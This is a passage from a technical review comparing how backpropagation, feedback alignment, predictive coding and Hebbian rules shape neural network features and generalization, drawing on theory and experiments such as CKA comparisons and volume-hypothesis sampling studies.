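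These results come from a linear network trained on eight items. They are good evidence that a learning rule can change the features a network uses to reach a perfect score, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a realistic network. The starting weights were also extremely small, with a standard deviation of 10⁻¹⁰, and their size matters a great deal.

### How the rule enters the equations

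Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, study non-linear networks as well, with any number of layers, by letting the number of neurons per layer go to infinity. Their main tool is the effective neural tangent kernel, a table of numbers K(μ, ν) that gives how much an error on training example ν moves the prediction for input μ. If Δ(ν) is the error on example ν, then

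rate of change of the prediction for μ = Σ_ν K(μ, ν) Δ(ν).

K can be computed one weight at a time. For each unit of error on example ν, a rule changes the weight from neuron j to neuron i by g̃_i(ν) × h_j(ν), where h_j is the sending neuron's activation. In backpropagation, g̃_i is the true gradient g_i, the rate at which the output changes with the total input to neuron i, while other rules use a substitute for g_i.

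The effect of that weight on the prediction for a different input μ is g_i(μ) × h_j(μ), and this is a fact about the network that no learning rule can alter. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all pairs of neurons gives, up to constants,

K(μ, ν) = Σ_layers [g(μ) · g̃(ν)] × [h(μ) · h(ν)].

The second bracket measures how similar the activations for the two inputs are. The first, where the learning rule enters the formula, measures how well the substitute gradient matches the true one. The last layer receives the true error under every rule studied, so its first bracket is always 1.

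In the two-weight network, K for backpropagation is 0.4 × 0.4 from the first weight plus 0.5 × 0.5 from the second, or 0.41. For feedback alignment with a backward weight of −1, K is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.25 = −0.15. The negative value means that the prediction initially moves away from the target, which matches the earlier calculation.

### Lazy and rich training

A very wide network can change its output a lot while each neuron changes very little, because many small changes add up. In the lazy regime, these changes are so small that the hidden activations effectively keep their random starting values and K stays fixed throughout training. In the rich regime, the activations change substantially, and K changes with them. The regime depends on how the network scales its output, which Bordelon and Pehlevan control with a single richness parameter.

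In the lazy regime, backpropagation can use every layer, but feedback alignment with independent backward weights can use only the last, because in earlier layers its random substitute for the true gradient has no average match with that gradient. The same is true of direct feedback alignment and an error-modulated Hebbian rule. Under all three rules, the network behaves exactly as if its hidden layers had stayed random and only its output weights had been trained.

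They also consider backward weights that start with a correlation ρ to the forward weights. This multiplies the contribution of a layer k steps below the last by ρᵏ. With a correlation of 0.5, a layer three steps down contributes an eighth of what it would under backpropagation.

In the lazy regime, every rule leaves the hidden representations where they started, so RSA or CKA would find no difference between the rules. But backpropagation has a different K from the other rules, so it can generalize differently to new inputs.

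The learning rule can also determine whether a lazy regime exists. Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida (2024), in *Local Loss Optimization in the Infinite Width*, analysed target propagation, in which a second, trained network sends each hidden layer a target activity. They found that target propagation has no lazy regime under the scalings they considered, assuming the second network is linear. In this sense, it favours learning new features more strongly than backpropagation or predictive coding does.

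In the rich regime, feedback alignment can improve its substitute gradients because the forward weights can align with the backward weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons on ten random input vectors. They measured how closely K matched the ideal pattern for the task, in which inputs with similar targets reinforce each other. Feedback alignment had the lowest match of the rules tested at the start of training, but a higher match than backpropagation at the end.

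One might expect that starting with better backward weights would help the hidden layer to learn more about the task. The reverse is true. For a two-layer linear network whose inputs have nothing in common, Bordelon and Pehlevan solve the equations exactly. Let c be the richness parameter times the size of the target, and let a be the distance that the hidden layer moves. Feedback alignment reaches zero error when

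a + ρa + ½a³ = c.

The first term on the left comes from new output weights reading the original hidden activity. The second is the hidden layer's movement as read by the original output weights, and the third comes from both changes together. If ρ is larger, a given movement of the hidden layer achieves more, so training finishes before the hidden layer has moved as far. The task-related part of the hidden layer's similarity pattern starts at 1 and ends at 1 + a², or at √(1 + c²) for backpropagation. With c = 2 the values are:

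| Rule | Final task-related similarity in the hidden layer | Final match between true and substitute gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2.24 | 2.24 (they are identical) |
| Feedback alignment, ρ = 0 | 2.39 | 0.70 |
| Feedback alignment, ρ = 1 | 1.72 | 1.36 |

With ρ = 1, the backward weights start as copies of the forward weights but stay fixed during training. This makes the substitute gradient more accurate than with ρ = 0, yet the hidden features change less. A rule's accuracy in approximating backpropagation's gradient is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes the features.

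Whether feedback alignment changes the features more than backpropagation depends on the richness. According to these formulas, feedback alignment with ρ = 0 changes them more only while c is below about 2.83. Above that, backpropagation changes them more, and the gap grows as c increases.

In the same network, the Hebbian rule instead strengthens the hidden activity for each example separately, and does so more while the error on that example is large. It does not make the hidden activity more similar for examples that share an answer. Most of the learning about the task happens in the output weights.

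The exact solution applies only to infinitely wide linear networks with unrelated inputs. The effect of ρ on K probably does not depend on linearity, since Bordelon and Pehlevan derive it for non-linear networks in the lazy regime. However, they demonstrate the reversed effect on features only in linear networks, with two and four layers. Their examples are small because the general theory requires a lot of computation for large datasets. They left open how well the rules generalize at different levels of richness.

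### Align, then memorise

*Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014) reported that forward weights adapt to the random backward ones. In *Align, then memorise* (2020), Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues worked out how this adaptation proceeds and which solution it leads to. They used a teacher network and a student network, each with one hidden layer. The teacher has fixed random weights and labels random inputs, and the student learns to reproduce the labels. In the limit of very high-dimensional inputs and unlimited data, a small set of equations predicts the student's error throughout training.

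Training with feedback alignment has two phases. In the first, the student's output weights grow in the direction of the backward weights until the two line up. The hidden layer then receives accurate error signals, but the output weights are useless for the task because they copy a random vector. In the second phase, the output weights move away from the backward weights to fit the teacher, which reduces the alignment.

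Several settings of the weights fit the teacher perfectly because, with the S-shaped activation function that Refinetti and colleagues used, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden neuron leaves the output unchanged. The starting weights determine which of these solutions backpropagation reaches. Feedback alignment consistently reaches the one that agrees best with the backward weights. Similarly, in the two-weight network, a backward weight of −1 led to two negative forward weights.

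Networks can't make this adjustment if their neurons output zero when their total input is negative, because reversing the signs then changes what a neuron computes. Suppose the teacher has two hidden neurons, both with positive output weights. The student can succeed only if at least two of its random backward weights are positive. The chance is a quarter for a student with two hidden neurons, half with three and 96% with eight. Extra hidden neurons therefore help more under feedback alignment than under backpropagation, which succeeded with two.

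Refinetti and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights but using the same backward weights. After direct feedback alignment, the cosine similarity between the weights of two such networks was between 0.5 and 1. After backpropagation it was at most 0.01. This measure exaggerates the variety among the backpropagation networks, because reordering the hidden neurons changes the weights without changing the features. The high similarity under direct feedback alignment is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that the backward weights act as a second random seed with a strong effect on what the network learns. An experiment that uses the same backward weights in every run could therefore greatly underestimate how much the rule's results vary.

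The same analysis may explain why feedback alignment does poorly on images. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for photographs, apply one small set of weights at every position in the image and fix most other possible connections at zero. The forward weights therefore have too little freedom to line up with arbitrary backward weights. The plain feedback alignment networks that did badly in Lance and Kieu's experiment were convolutional.

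In *How and When Random Feedback Works*, Garg and Vempala (2021) studied two-layer linear networks and found that the alignment and fitting phases can be thoroughly interleaved, with the error repeatedly rising and falling. They also proved that feedback alignment and gradient descent can reach nearly equal error with nearly unrelated features.

Their example has a single hidden neuron and a target with n independent components, one of strength 1 and the rest of strength 0.5. Gradient descent makes the neuron respond to the strongest component, while feedback alignment makes it respond to a random mixture of components. For n = 10,000, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that the two trained networks' errors differ by less than 0.1% and that the overlap between their neurons' input weights is at most 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction.

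But both of these networks are very bad at the task. One hidden neuron can capture only a tiny part of a target with 10,000 components, so it hardly matters which part it captures. When the hidden layer is large enough to fit the target exactly, both rules fit it, and the first-layer weights they produce span the same set of directions. In a network that had learned most of its task, the features learned by the two rules could differ much less than they do in the theorem.

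Feedback alignment changes which perfect solution the network reaches, and other rules can make some perfect solutions unreachable. In *Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025), some neurons follow the gradient and others follow it in reverse, a combination that does not minimize any objective. If w₂ in the two-weight network follows the reversed rule, only solutions in which w₂ is larger than w₁ in absolute value remain stable. The network reaches none of them from the usual start at 0.5 and 0.4, because the sum of the squared weights stays at 0.41 and a product of 1 requires a sum of at least 2.

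Large linear networks tolerate the reversal better. Ninou and colleagues calculate that the perfect solutions can remain stable when up to half of the hidden neurons' output connections follow the reversed rule, depending on the network's shape. Beyond that limit, learning can become chaotic.

### Saddle points and predictive coding

A saddle point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero even though moving the weights in some direction would reduce the error. The simplest example is the origin, where every weight is zero. Networks that start near the origin can stay there for a long time, and the delay gets longer with depth.

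Suppose a network is a chain of five weights, each equal to 0.01, and is trained to turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. The backpropagation gradient for each weight is about the product of the other four, or 0.00000001. Predictive coding, once its activity has settled, minimizes the squared error divided by 1 + w₅² + (w₅w₄)² and so on, where w₅ is the last weight in the chain. Increasing w₅ alone reduces this quantity, even while the prediction is almost zero. The gradient for w₅ is about 0.01, a million times larger than under backpropagation. Once w₅ has grown, w₄ can grow in the same way.

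Innocenti, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?*, proved that in linear networks of any depth, the error surface for predictive coding curves downward in some direction at the origin. The surface for backpropagation has zero curvature there when the network has two or more hidden layers. For predictive coding, they also proved downward curvature at a wider class of saddles and conjecture that it exists at all of them.

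In their experiments on standard image tasks, non-linear networks trained with predictive coding left the origin much sooner than those trained with backpropagation at the same learning rate. However, the experiments started these networks unusually close to the origin and used plain SGD. Adam and skip connections (links that let a signal bypass a layer) also help networks trained with backpropagation leave the origin.

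The theorem is about speed, and what it implies for features is less clear. Gradient descent that starts near the origin often moves from one saddle to the next, adding one independent component to its solution each time. This favours solutions with few components, which can generalize better on tasks such as filling in missing entries in a table. If predictive coding skipped the intermediate saddles, it might no longer favour such solutions. But the predictive coding networks also paused at a second plateau, so they may learn in the same stages, only faster. Innocenti, Singh and colleagues note that no existing theory of generalization resolves this question.

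The advantage may also disappear in large networks. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, show that the regime with fast escapes becomes unstable as networks grow wider or deeper. Within the family of weight and learning-rate scalings they consider, exactly the same ones keep training stable and let the features change in linear predictive coding networks as in backpropagation. Under these scalings, the quantity that divides the squared error approaches 1 as width increases relative to depth, so predictive coding's gradients approach backpropagation's. The relative difference shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width.

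The proof covers linear networks whose activity has settled completely. In experiments, the gradients of the two rules were almost perfectly aligned in wide convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and in a 12-block Transformer trained on Shakespeare's text, provided that the activity had settled. These runs lasted only 100 training steps, partly because the deepest networks needed up to 100,000 relaxation steps for each update. Small differences could still accumulate over a full training run.

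Large language models are typically at least ten times as wide as they are deep. If the result holds throughout training, a language model trained with predictive coding under one of these scalings would probably learn much the same features as one trained with backpropagation. Other scalings could lead to a different result. Ishikawa and colleagues found that weighting the output error more heavily while the activity settles can move predictive coding's updates toward those of the Gauss–Newton method, which corrects the gradient for how strongly each hidden direction affects the output. Differences from backpropagation should be easiest to find in deep, narrow networks, where the activity also takes longest to settle.

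## Whether good generalization needs gradient descent

A network with far more weights than training examples can fit those examples in countless ways, some of which fail on new examples. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, a talk on their experiments, Chiang, Ni and colleagues pointed out that a small image network can label all its training images correctly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Ordinary training does not produce networks like that. One explanation is that gradient descent is biased toward solutions that generalize.

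The volume hypothesis instead holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up most of the volume, so almost any search would find one. Differences in volume can be enormous, because a solution that tolerates twice as large a change in each of N weights occupies 2ᴺ times the volume (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*). If the hypothesis held fully, the learning rule would matter little for generalization. Feedback alignment or predictive coding would generalize about as well as backpropagation, provided they could fit the training data and did not favour unusual solutions.

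In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) describe a strong and a weaker version of the idea. In the strong version, the chance that training ends at a given weight setting depends only on how well that setting fits the data and how probable it was before training. They think this is likely false for real networks. They endorse the weaker version, in which volume determines which region of good solutions training reaches, but the optimizer can still favour some points within that region.

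### Guess and check

The most direct test is to remove the learning rule. In a procedure called guess-and-check, an experimenter draws random weights, checks whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until it does. The procedure is not biased toward any particular set of weights that fits the data.

Guess-and-check works only for tiny datasets. The chance that a random network fits n examples is the chance that it gets the first one right, times the chance that it gets the second right given that it got the first right, and so on. Each factor is roughly the test accuracy of guess-and-check trained on the earlier examples. With two classes and accuracy stuck at 50%, fitting 16 examples takes about 65,000 draws and fitting 32 takes about 4 billion. If accuracy were 90% at every step, fitting 32 examples would take only about 29 draws. Fitting 600 would take about 3 × 10²⁷ draws,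 or 90 billion years at a billion networks per second.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing at random a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a very small language model, is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Other networks would model language equally well, so the chance of drawing a good one is higher, but it is still too small for anyone ever to find one this way.

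### Early experiments

The first support for the hypothesis was indirect. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) estimated how often SGD and random sampling would each arrive at a given function that fits the training data. The two probabilities correlated closely, and the paper concluded that SGD is not the main source of a network's preference for simple functions. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) measured volumes directly for a small network that separates points on a spiral. Typical networks that fit the training data had very high test accuracy, and deeper ones did better.

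Chiang, Ni and colleagues then ran guess-and-check itself in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 2 to 32 training images from two classes, and reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They explained in the talk that they had compared only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights. Without that restriction, SGD did much better, because most of the networks that guess-and-check finds have higher losses.

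Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a more basic problem with the earlier experiments, which had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. Such a network produces very large outputs, so once it labels the training images correctly, its loss is almost zero, the gradients vanish and learning effectively stops. With these starting weights and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, but guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this network changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted labels.

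They also ran SGD on networks found by guess-and-check, which already fitted the training images perfectly. This further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, so at this data size gradient descent improves generalization beyond what fitting the training data achieves.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein used the same comparison to ask why larger networks often generalize better. If changing a network's size affects generalization equally under SGD and guess-and-check, the architecture is probably responsible, whereas an effect that appears only under SGD must involve how SGD searches.

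Making the networks wider improved SGD's accuracy but left that of guess-and-check mostly unchanged. Wider random networks were no more likely to fit the data, but SGD found solutions with larger margins, meaning that an image has to change more before its predicted label does. Making the networks deeper lowered the accuracy of guess-and-check and either lowered SGD's or left it flat. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, because they could test only training sets of 32 images or fewer, and deep networks do well with plenty of data.

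*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves theorems about both directions in a simpler setting, matrix factorization. The network is a product of weight matrices, with or without a non-linear function between them, and the task is to recover a whole table of numbers from a few measurements of it. Recovery is possible because the table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are mixtures of a few patterns.

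Guess-and-check generalizes worse as the network gets wider, and in the limit of infinite width, the training data don't help it predict the unmeasured part of the table at all. Gradient descent from small starting weights can still recover that part, so this is the first proven case in which guess-and-check is inferior. Guess-and-check does generalize better as the network gets deeper.

A two-by-two table illustrates both results. Its first row is 6 and 3, its second row starts with 2, and the last entry is missing. If the table has rank one, the second row is a third of the first and the missing entry is 1.

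In a very wide random network, each entry is a sum of many small random terms, and the four entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so knowing that a network produces 6, 3 and 2 doesn't help predict the fourth. A deep random network multiplies many random matrices. Each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound until the product is very close to rank one. Nearly every deep random network that produces 6, 3 and 2 must therefore produce a fourth entry close to 1. Gradient descent from tiny weights also gives about 1, even in a wide network, because it builds up its solution one component at a time.

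Depth helps here because deep random products favour low-rank tables, and this table has low rank. The same bias would hurt if the table had higher rank. That may be why depth helped in these theorems and hurt in Peleg and Hein's image experiments, although the two settings differ in many other ways. The theorems also describe limits of very large width or depth with a fixed amount of data, whereas developers usually train larger networks on more data.

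### What more data does to random search

Each new training example eliminates the weight settings that get it wrong. A setting with 95% test accuracy survives a new example 95% of the time, and one with 70% accuracy survives 70% of the time. Suppose the 70% settings start with a million times the volume of the 95% settings. The two groups have equal volumes after about 45 examples, and the 95% group is about 18 million times as large after 100. This is consistent with Fan, Sandlund and Ko's analysis, in which good solutions that are relatively small when data are scarce become relatively large as data are added.

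How much data this takes depends on how much volume the good solutions occupy initially. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) showed that randomly chosen networks that fit the training data generalize well if a narrow "teacher" network could have produced the labels. This result assumes that each weight can take only a limited set of values. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended it to continuous weights in networks of any depth.

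Their proof shows how a huge number of weight settings can make a big network compute the same function as a small one. If ten neurons in a layer of 1,000 are enough to compute the true function, the other 990 can be switched off with strongly negative biases (constants added to a neuron's total input) and weak connections from the ten. The weights leading out of those 990 can then take any value, so only about 1% of the weights between two such layers need particular values, and even those can vary a little.

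If a network of width w and depth d can compute the true function, then a random fitting network of width W and depth D makes an error on new examples with probability at most about

w × d × W × D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms, where n is the number of training examples. An error here is a prediction that misses by more than a set tolerance. For w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product on top is 200,000, although the large network has roughly 10 million weights. A similar but weaker guarantee holds when some of the training labels are wrong.

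The bound gets weaker as W increases, so it does not conflict with Alexander and colleagues' result on width. With 600 examples, it would guarantee nothing about the network just described. But it shows that, given enough data and a simple enough target, a network can generalize well even if its optimizer has no preference for simple solutions.

### Sampling at intermediate data sizes

By 2025 the experiments seemed to contradict each other. Peleg and Hein had found a clear advantage for SGD. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used simulation techniques from molecular physics to estimate volumes on four tasks. They found that typical networks with low training loss often did as well as SGD-trained networks or better. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), adds that the advantage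 over SGD is larger in narrower networks.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that Yang and colleagues had used much more training data. To examine the range in between, they trained networks on 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes, either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1.

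Guess-and-check would never have finished, so the researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The algorithm continually estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and it is less likely to accept a move to a common combination than to a rare one. Once the walk visits every combination about equally often, the estimates give the combinations' relative volumes. The longest run took almost four weeks.

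The table covers the smallest of the three networks. It compares the test accuracy of the most common kind of fitting network with that of the same architecture trained by gradient descent. Full-batch training uses all the examples at every step, and SGD uses a few at a time.

| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient training | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 digits | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
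| 300 digits | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 digits | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| 30 clothing | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| 300 clothing | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| 600 clothing | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

As the training set grew from 30 to 300 images, the advantage of gradient training shrank for every architecture, dataset and training method. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias toward certain solutions matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture explains more with more data. This would account for both earlier findings.

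The reconciliation is plausible but incomplete. Between 300 and 600 images, SGD's advantage grew slightly in three of the six comparisons, and at 600 images gradient training still led in all six, by 5 to 14 percentage points. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. On the digits, the smallest network found by random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as the one from full-batch training at 30 images, and 2.2 times as many at 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Binary weights may matter too, since Yang and colleagues studied continuous ones.

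Wider networks generally did better under random sampling in these experiments, whereas width made little difference in Peleg and Hein's experiments and was harmful in Alexander and colleagues' theorem. The effect of width seems to depend on the architecture and the task.

Gradient descent can generalize worse than random sampling from the solutions that fit the training data. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it begins to generalize. Zhang, Shang and colleagues, in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare the early fit to a liquid cooled so fast that it sets as a disordered glass. They found that gradient-based optimizers can trap a network in solutions that do not generalize, while typical solutions with equally low training loss do better. Other learning rules that fit the data could therefore also generalize worse than random sampling.

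### Features and unfamiliar inputs

Even if the volume hypothesis is entirely correct, it answers only part of the question about learning rules. Pakman and colleagues sort networks by training and test accuracy, so they treat two networks with the same scores as the same, however those networks compute their answers. The networks' features may well differ, because random sampling imposes none of the constraints, such as small weights, that gave Braun and colleagues' perfect solutions a shared pattern of similarities. Two learning rules could therefore both find solutions of the common, well-generalizing kind and still produce different features. Nobody has yet shown whether typical networks that fit the training data have the features that gradient descent produces.

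The results also concern new examples of the same kind as the training data. In the earlier example of cows on grass, the grass detector and the outline detector can both score 100% if the test photographs show grass too, and more photographs of this kind will never rule out either one. Which one fills more of the space then depends on the architecture, and which one training finds may also depend on the learning rule. Pakman and colleagues similarly object that "generalizing well" depends on which new examples count, not on the training set alone. A large volume of networks with high test accuracy does not by itself support arguments based on counting the goals a trained system might have, since those goals may differ only in situations that neither the training set nor the test set contains.

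## Experiments that train the same network with different rules

Random sampling removes the learning rule. A more direct approach is to train one network with backpropagation and another with a different rule, keeping the architecture, data and task the same, and compare what they learn. The difficulty is finding a second rule that trains the network well enough for the comparison to be informative.

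### Feedback alignment on small photographs

Lance and Kieu trained a network with two convolutional layers and three fully connected layers on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). They used the Adam optimizer for all five rules and searched for each rule's learning rate separately. Two of the rules were plain feedback alignment. One sent errors back through a dense random matrix, which does not preserve the spatial layout of the image, and the other slid a small random filter across the image, as a convolutional layer does. Of the two sign-matching rules, one used backward weights of random sizes and the other used one common size per layer.

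| Rule | Test accuracy | CKA with backpropagation, first layer | CKA with backpropagation, deeper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.8% | | |
| Feedback alignment, dense | 35.8% | 0.60 | 0.09 in the last layer |
| Feedback alignment, convolutional | 40.1% | 0.72 | 0.06 in the last layer |
| Sign-matching, random sizes | 74.3% | 0.99 | 0.94 in the second, 0.75–0.87 in the last three |
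| Sign-matching, equal sizes | 75.7% | 0.99 | 0.93 in the second, 0.75–0.87 in the last three |

Lance and Kieu conclude that sign-matching succeeds by imitating backpropagation, and their other measurements support this. During training, the error signals in the sign-matching networks soon pointed in nearly the same direction as the true gradient. The networks' shared random seed may have raised the similarity somewhat, since it probably gave them the same starting weights.

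They also conclude that plain feedback alignment learns fundamentally different representations. This is harder to accept, because much of the low similarity probably reflects a failure to learn. The second layer of the network trained with dense feedback resembled the first layer of the backpropagation-trained network more than the second, which suggests that it added little to what the layer before it had computed. In the convolutional layers, the error signals stayed far from the true gradient. With convolutional feedback, the signs of the forward and backward weights agreed about half the time, as expected by chance, so the alignment that makes the rule work in simpler networks had hardly begun.

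Lance and Kieu found the same pattern when they compared only images that both networks classified correctly. This is inconclusive because a network that is right about a third of the time can get some images right using crude features such as brightness. A backpropagation network stopped early, at about 40% accuracy, would have been a fairer comparison. The failure to learn is itself an effect of the rule, but we can infer little from it about the features that a competent feedback alignment network would have.

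A low CKA score between two networks, even two good ones, doesn't necessarily mean that they represent different things. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicated features alone can push the score toward zero when two networks represent the same things. Suppose one network has 100 unrelated features of equal strength, and another has the same features but 1,000 copies of one of them. Their CKA is about 0.11, although a later layer could compute the same things from either network's features.

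Networks can also differ despite high scores. For each network, Lance and Kieu identified the three channels (filters in a convolutional layer) in the second layer that most influenced its answers to 1,000 photographs of dogs, then found the nine test images that activated each channel most strongly. In the backpropagation network, these included small white dogs and dogs with distinctive fur. The sign-matching network with random sizes gave similar results, with small dogs and puppies. But in the network with equal sizes, the top channels responded to birds and to elongated objects such as ships and planes, a difference that was not apparent from its accuracy or second-layer CKA.

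Lance and Kieu suggest that this network uses a different internal process to classify dogs. They may be right, but their measure of influence ignores whether a channel counts for or against the chosen class, so a channel that helps rule out birds could rank highly. The two results do not conflict, because CKA ignores how a layer divides its information among channels. A second backpropagation network with a different seed might also have used different channels for dogs.

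### Predictive coding and interference

Predictive coding is a better test case because it can learn well without reproducing backpropagation's updates. Song and colleagues argue that letting the activity settle before changing the weights reduces interference, meaning unwanted changes to outputs that were already correct. Their smallest simulation uses the earlier example of the bear at the river. One input feeds one hidden neuron, which feeds two outputs, one for sound and one for smell. All the weights start at 1, so both outputs start at 1. The targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell, and the learning rate is 0.2.

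With linear neurons, backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden neuron and the weight from that neuron to the sound output, both to 0.8. The next prediction is 0.64 for sound and 0.80 for smell, so the smell prediction is now wrong.

In predictive coding, the hidden activity first falls from 1 to 0.67, where the pulls from the input and the two targets balance. This makes the smell prediction 0.33 too low, so the weight leading to the smell output rises to 1.04. The weight to the sound output falls to 0.91 and the weight into the hidden neuron to 0.93. The next prediction is 0.85 for sound and 0.97 for smell. This step is smaller, but the smell prediction worsens by only 0.17 for each unit of improvement in the sound prediction, compared with 0.56 under backpropagation.

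Song and colleagues measure interference by target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the actual change in the outputs and the change needed. For the step above, target alignment is 0.87 for backpropagation and 0.99 for predictive coding. In random linear networks of up to 25 layers, it fell with depth under backpropagation but stayed much higher under predictive coding.

They then tested whether lower interference helps with learning, mostly on Fashion-MNIST and with 32 neurons in each hidden layer. They chose the best learning rate for each rule separately and ran most experiments with ten seeds. Predictive coding did better in all of these situations:

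- changing the weights after every single image, instead of averaging over a batch
- learning from few images per class
- alternating every four updates between two sets of five classes that shared the same output neurons
- adapting when the experimenters reshuffled the meanings of five of the ten outputs every 64 epochs
- training a 15-layer network, where the test error fell faster

Predictive coding also did better with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with three seeds each. The article shows the sizes of the advantages in graphs and mostly describes them as "notable", with a particularly large difference on the task with reshuffled outputs.

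Song and colleagues deliberately used small networks because very large ones exceed 95% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST whatever the learning rule, which leaves no room for a difference. The 15-layer networks were also only 64 neurons wide. According to the theory of Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, predictive coding differs most from backpropagation in deep, narrow networks, at least when they are linear, so predictive coding's advantage may shrink in networks with the proportions of a large language model. The comparison also counts weight updates or examples rather than computation, and each predictive coding update typically needed about 60 rounds of settling.

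These tests measured errors, so they don't show whether networks trained with the two rules learned different features. Song and colleagues' simulations of human behaviour address that question more directly. In the experiment they simulated, people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and the other when it was red. Later, a single trial combined the red background with the force that normally went with blue. This changed how people compensated the next time the background was blue, even though they had not seen blue on that trial.

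Song and colleagues modelled this with a network that has one hidden neuron for each background. Under backpropagation, the "blue" neuron is inactive when the background is red, so none of the weights leaving it can change. Under predictive coding, the familiar force activates the "blue" neuron while the network settles, and its weights then change too. Only predictive coding reproduced the pattern in the human data, even though they fitted the learning rates and the spread of the starting weights separately for each rule. Larger, fully connected networks gave the same result, as did a simulation of a brain-scanning study in which losing money on one option raised the expected value of the other.

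This shows that two learning rules can produce different associations from the same experience. It is weaker evidence that the brain uses predictive coding, because researchers had already explained the same behaviour with Bayesian models that infer the context.

Later work supports the claim about forgetting. *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2025) trained networks on a series of tasks while replaying generated examples of earlier ones. Networks that used predictive coding retained the earlier tasks 15.3% better on average than those that used backpropagation.

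*A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) found that standard predictive coding leaves several early layers with weak gradients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Changing the order in which the layers settle spread learning across more layers. Two networks trained with predictive coding may therefore differ in which layers learn.

Song and colleagues got their CIFAR-10 result with a faster variant that changes the weights at every settling step. They point out that the first updates in such a scheme can match backpropagation's, so this experiment is a less clean test of letting the network settle before changing its weights. To keep the number of updates equal, they ran backpropagation for 16 steps on each batch of images instead of the usual one.

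*Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes earlier predictive coding networks as comparable to backpropagation on CIFAR-10 but less competitive on ImageNet. Kerjan and colleagues have since narrowed the ImageNet gap to about one percentage point. No large advantage like those in the small networks has appeared at that scale.

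### What Hebbian networks learn

In all the networks discussed so far, every layer receives errors based on the labels. The hidden layers of a Hebbian network usually learn without labels, so their features might be much less useful for classification.

Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained three convolutional layers with Hebbian rules for one epoch on CIFAR-10 images, without labels. They then froze those layers and used backpropagation to train a single classification layer on top. For comparison, they trained the same architecture entirely with backpropagation. The table gives the best test accuracy over 20 epochs.

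| How the convolutional layers learned | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hebbian, soft competition | 79.2% |
| Backpropagation | 77.7% |
| Hebbian, hard competition with extra mechanisms | 76.0% |
| Hebbian, hard competition | 74.8% |
| Hebbian, no competition | 19.9% |

Competition makes neurons learn different things. Without it, they tend to converge on the same dominant pattern in the images. Under hard competition, only the most active channel at each position in the image updates its weights, while soft competition lets the others change too. The extra mechanisms were inhibition between neighbouring positions and an activity threshold that adapts as a neuron becomes more or less active.

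Over five seeds, final accuracy averaged 79.5% for soft competition, 76.9% for backpropagation and 75.6% for the best version of hard competition. The comparison favoured the Hebbian networks in some ways. The hard-competition networks, unlike the backpropagation network, received images with the correlations between pixels removed. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón also note that backpropagation benefits more from extra layers and longer training.

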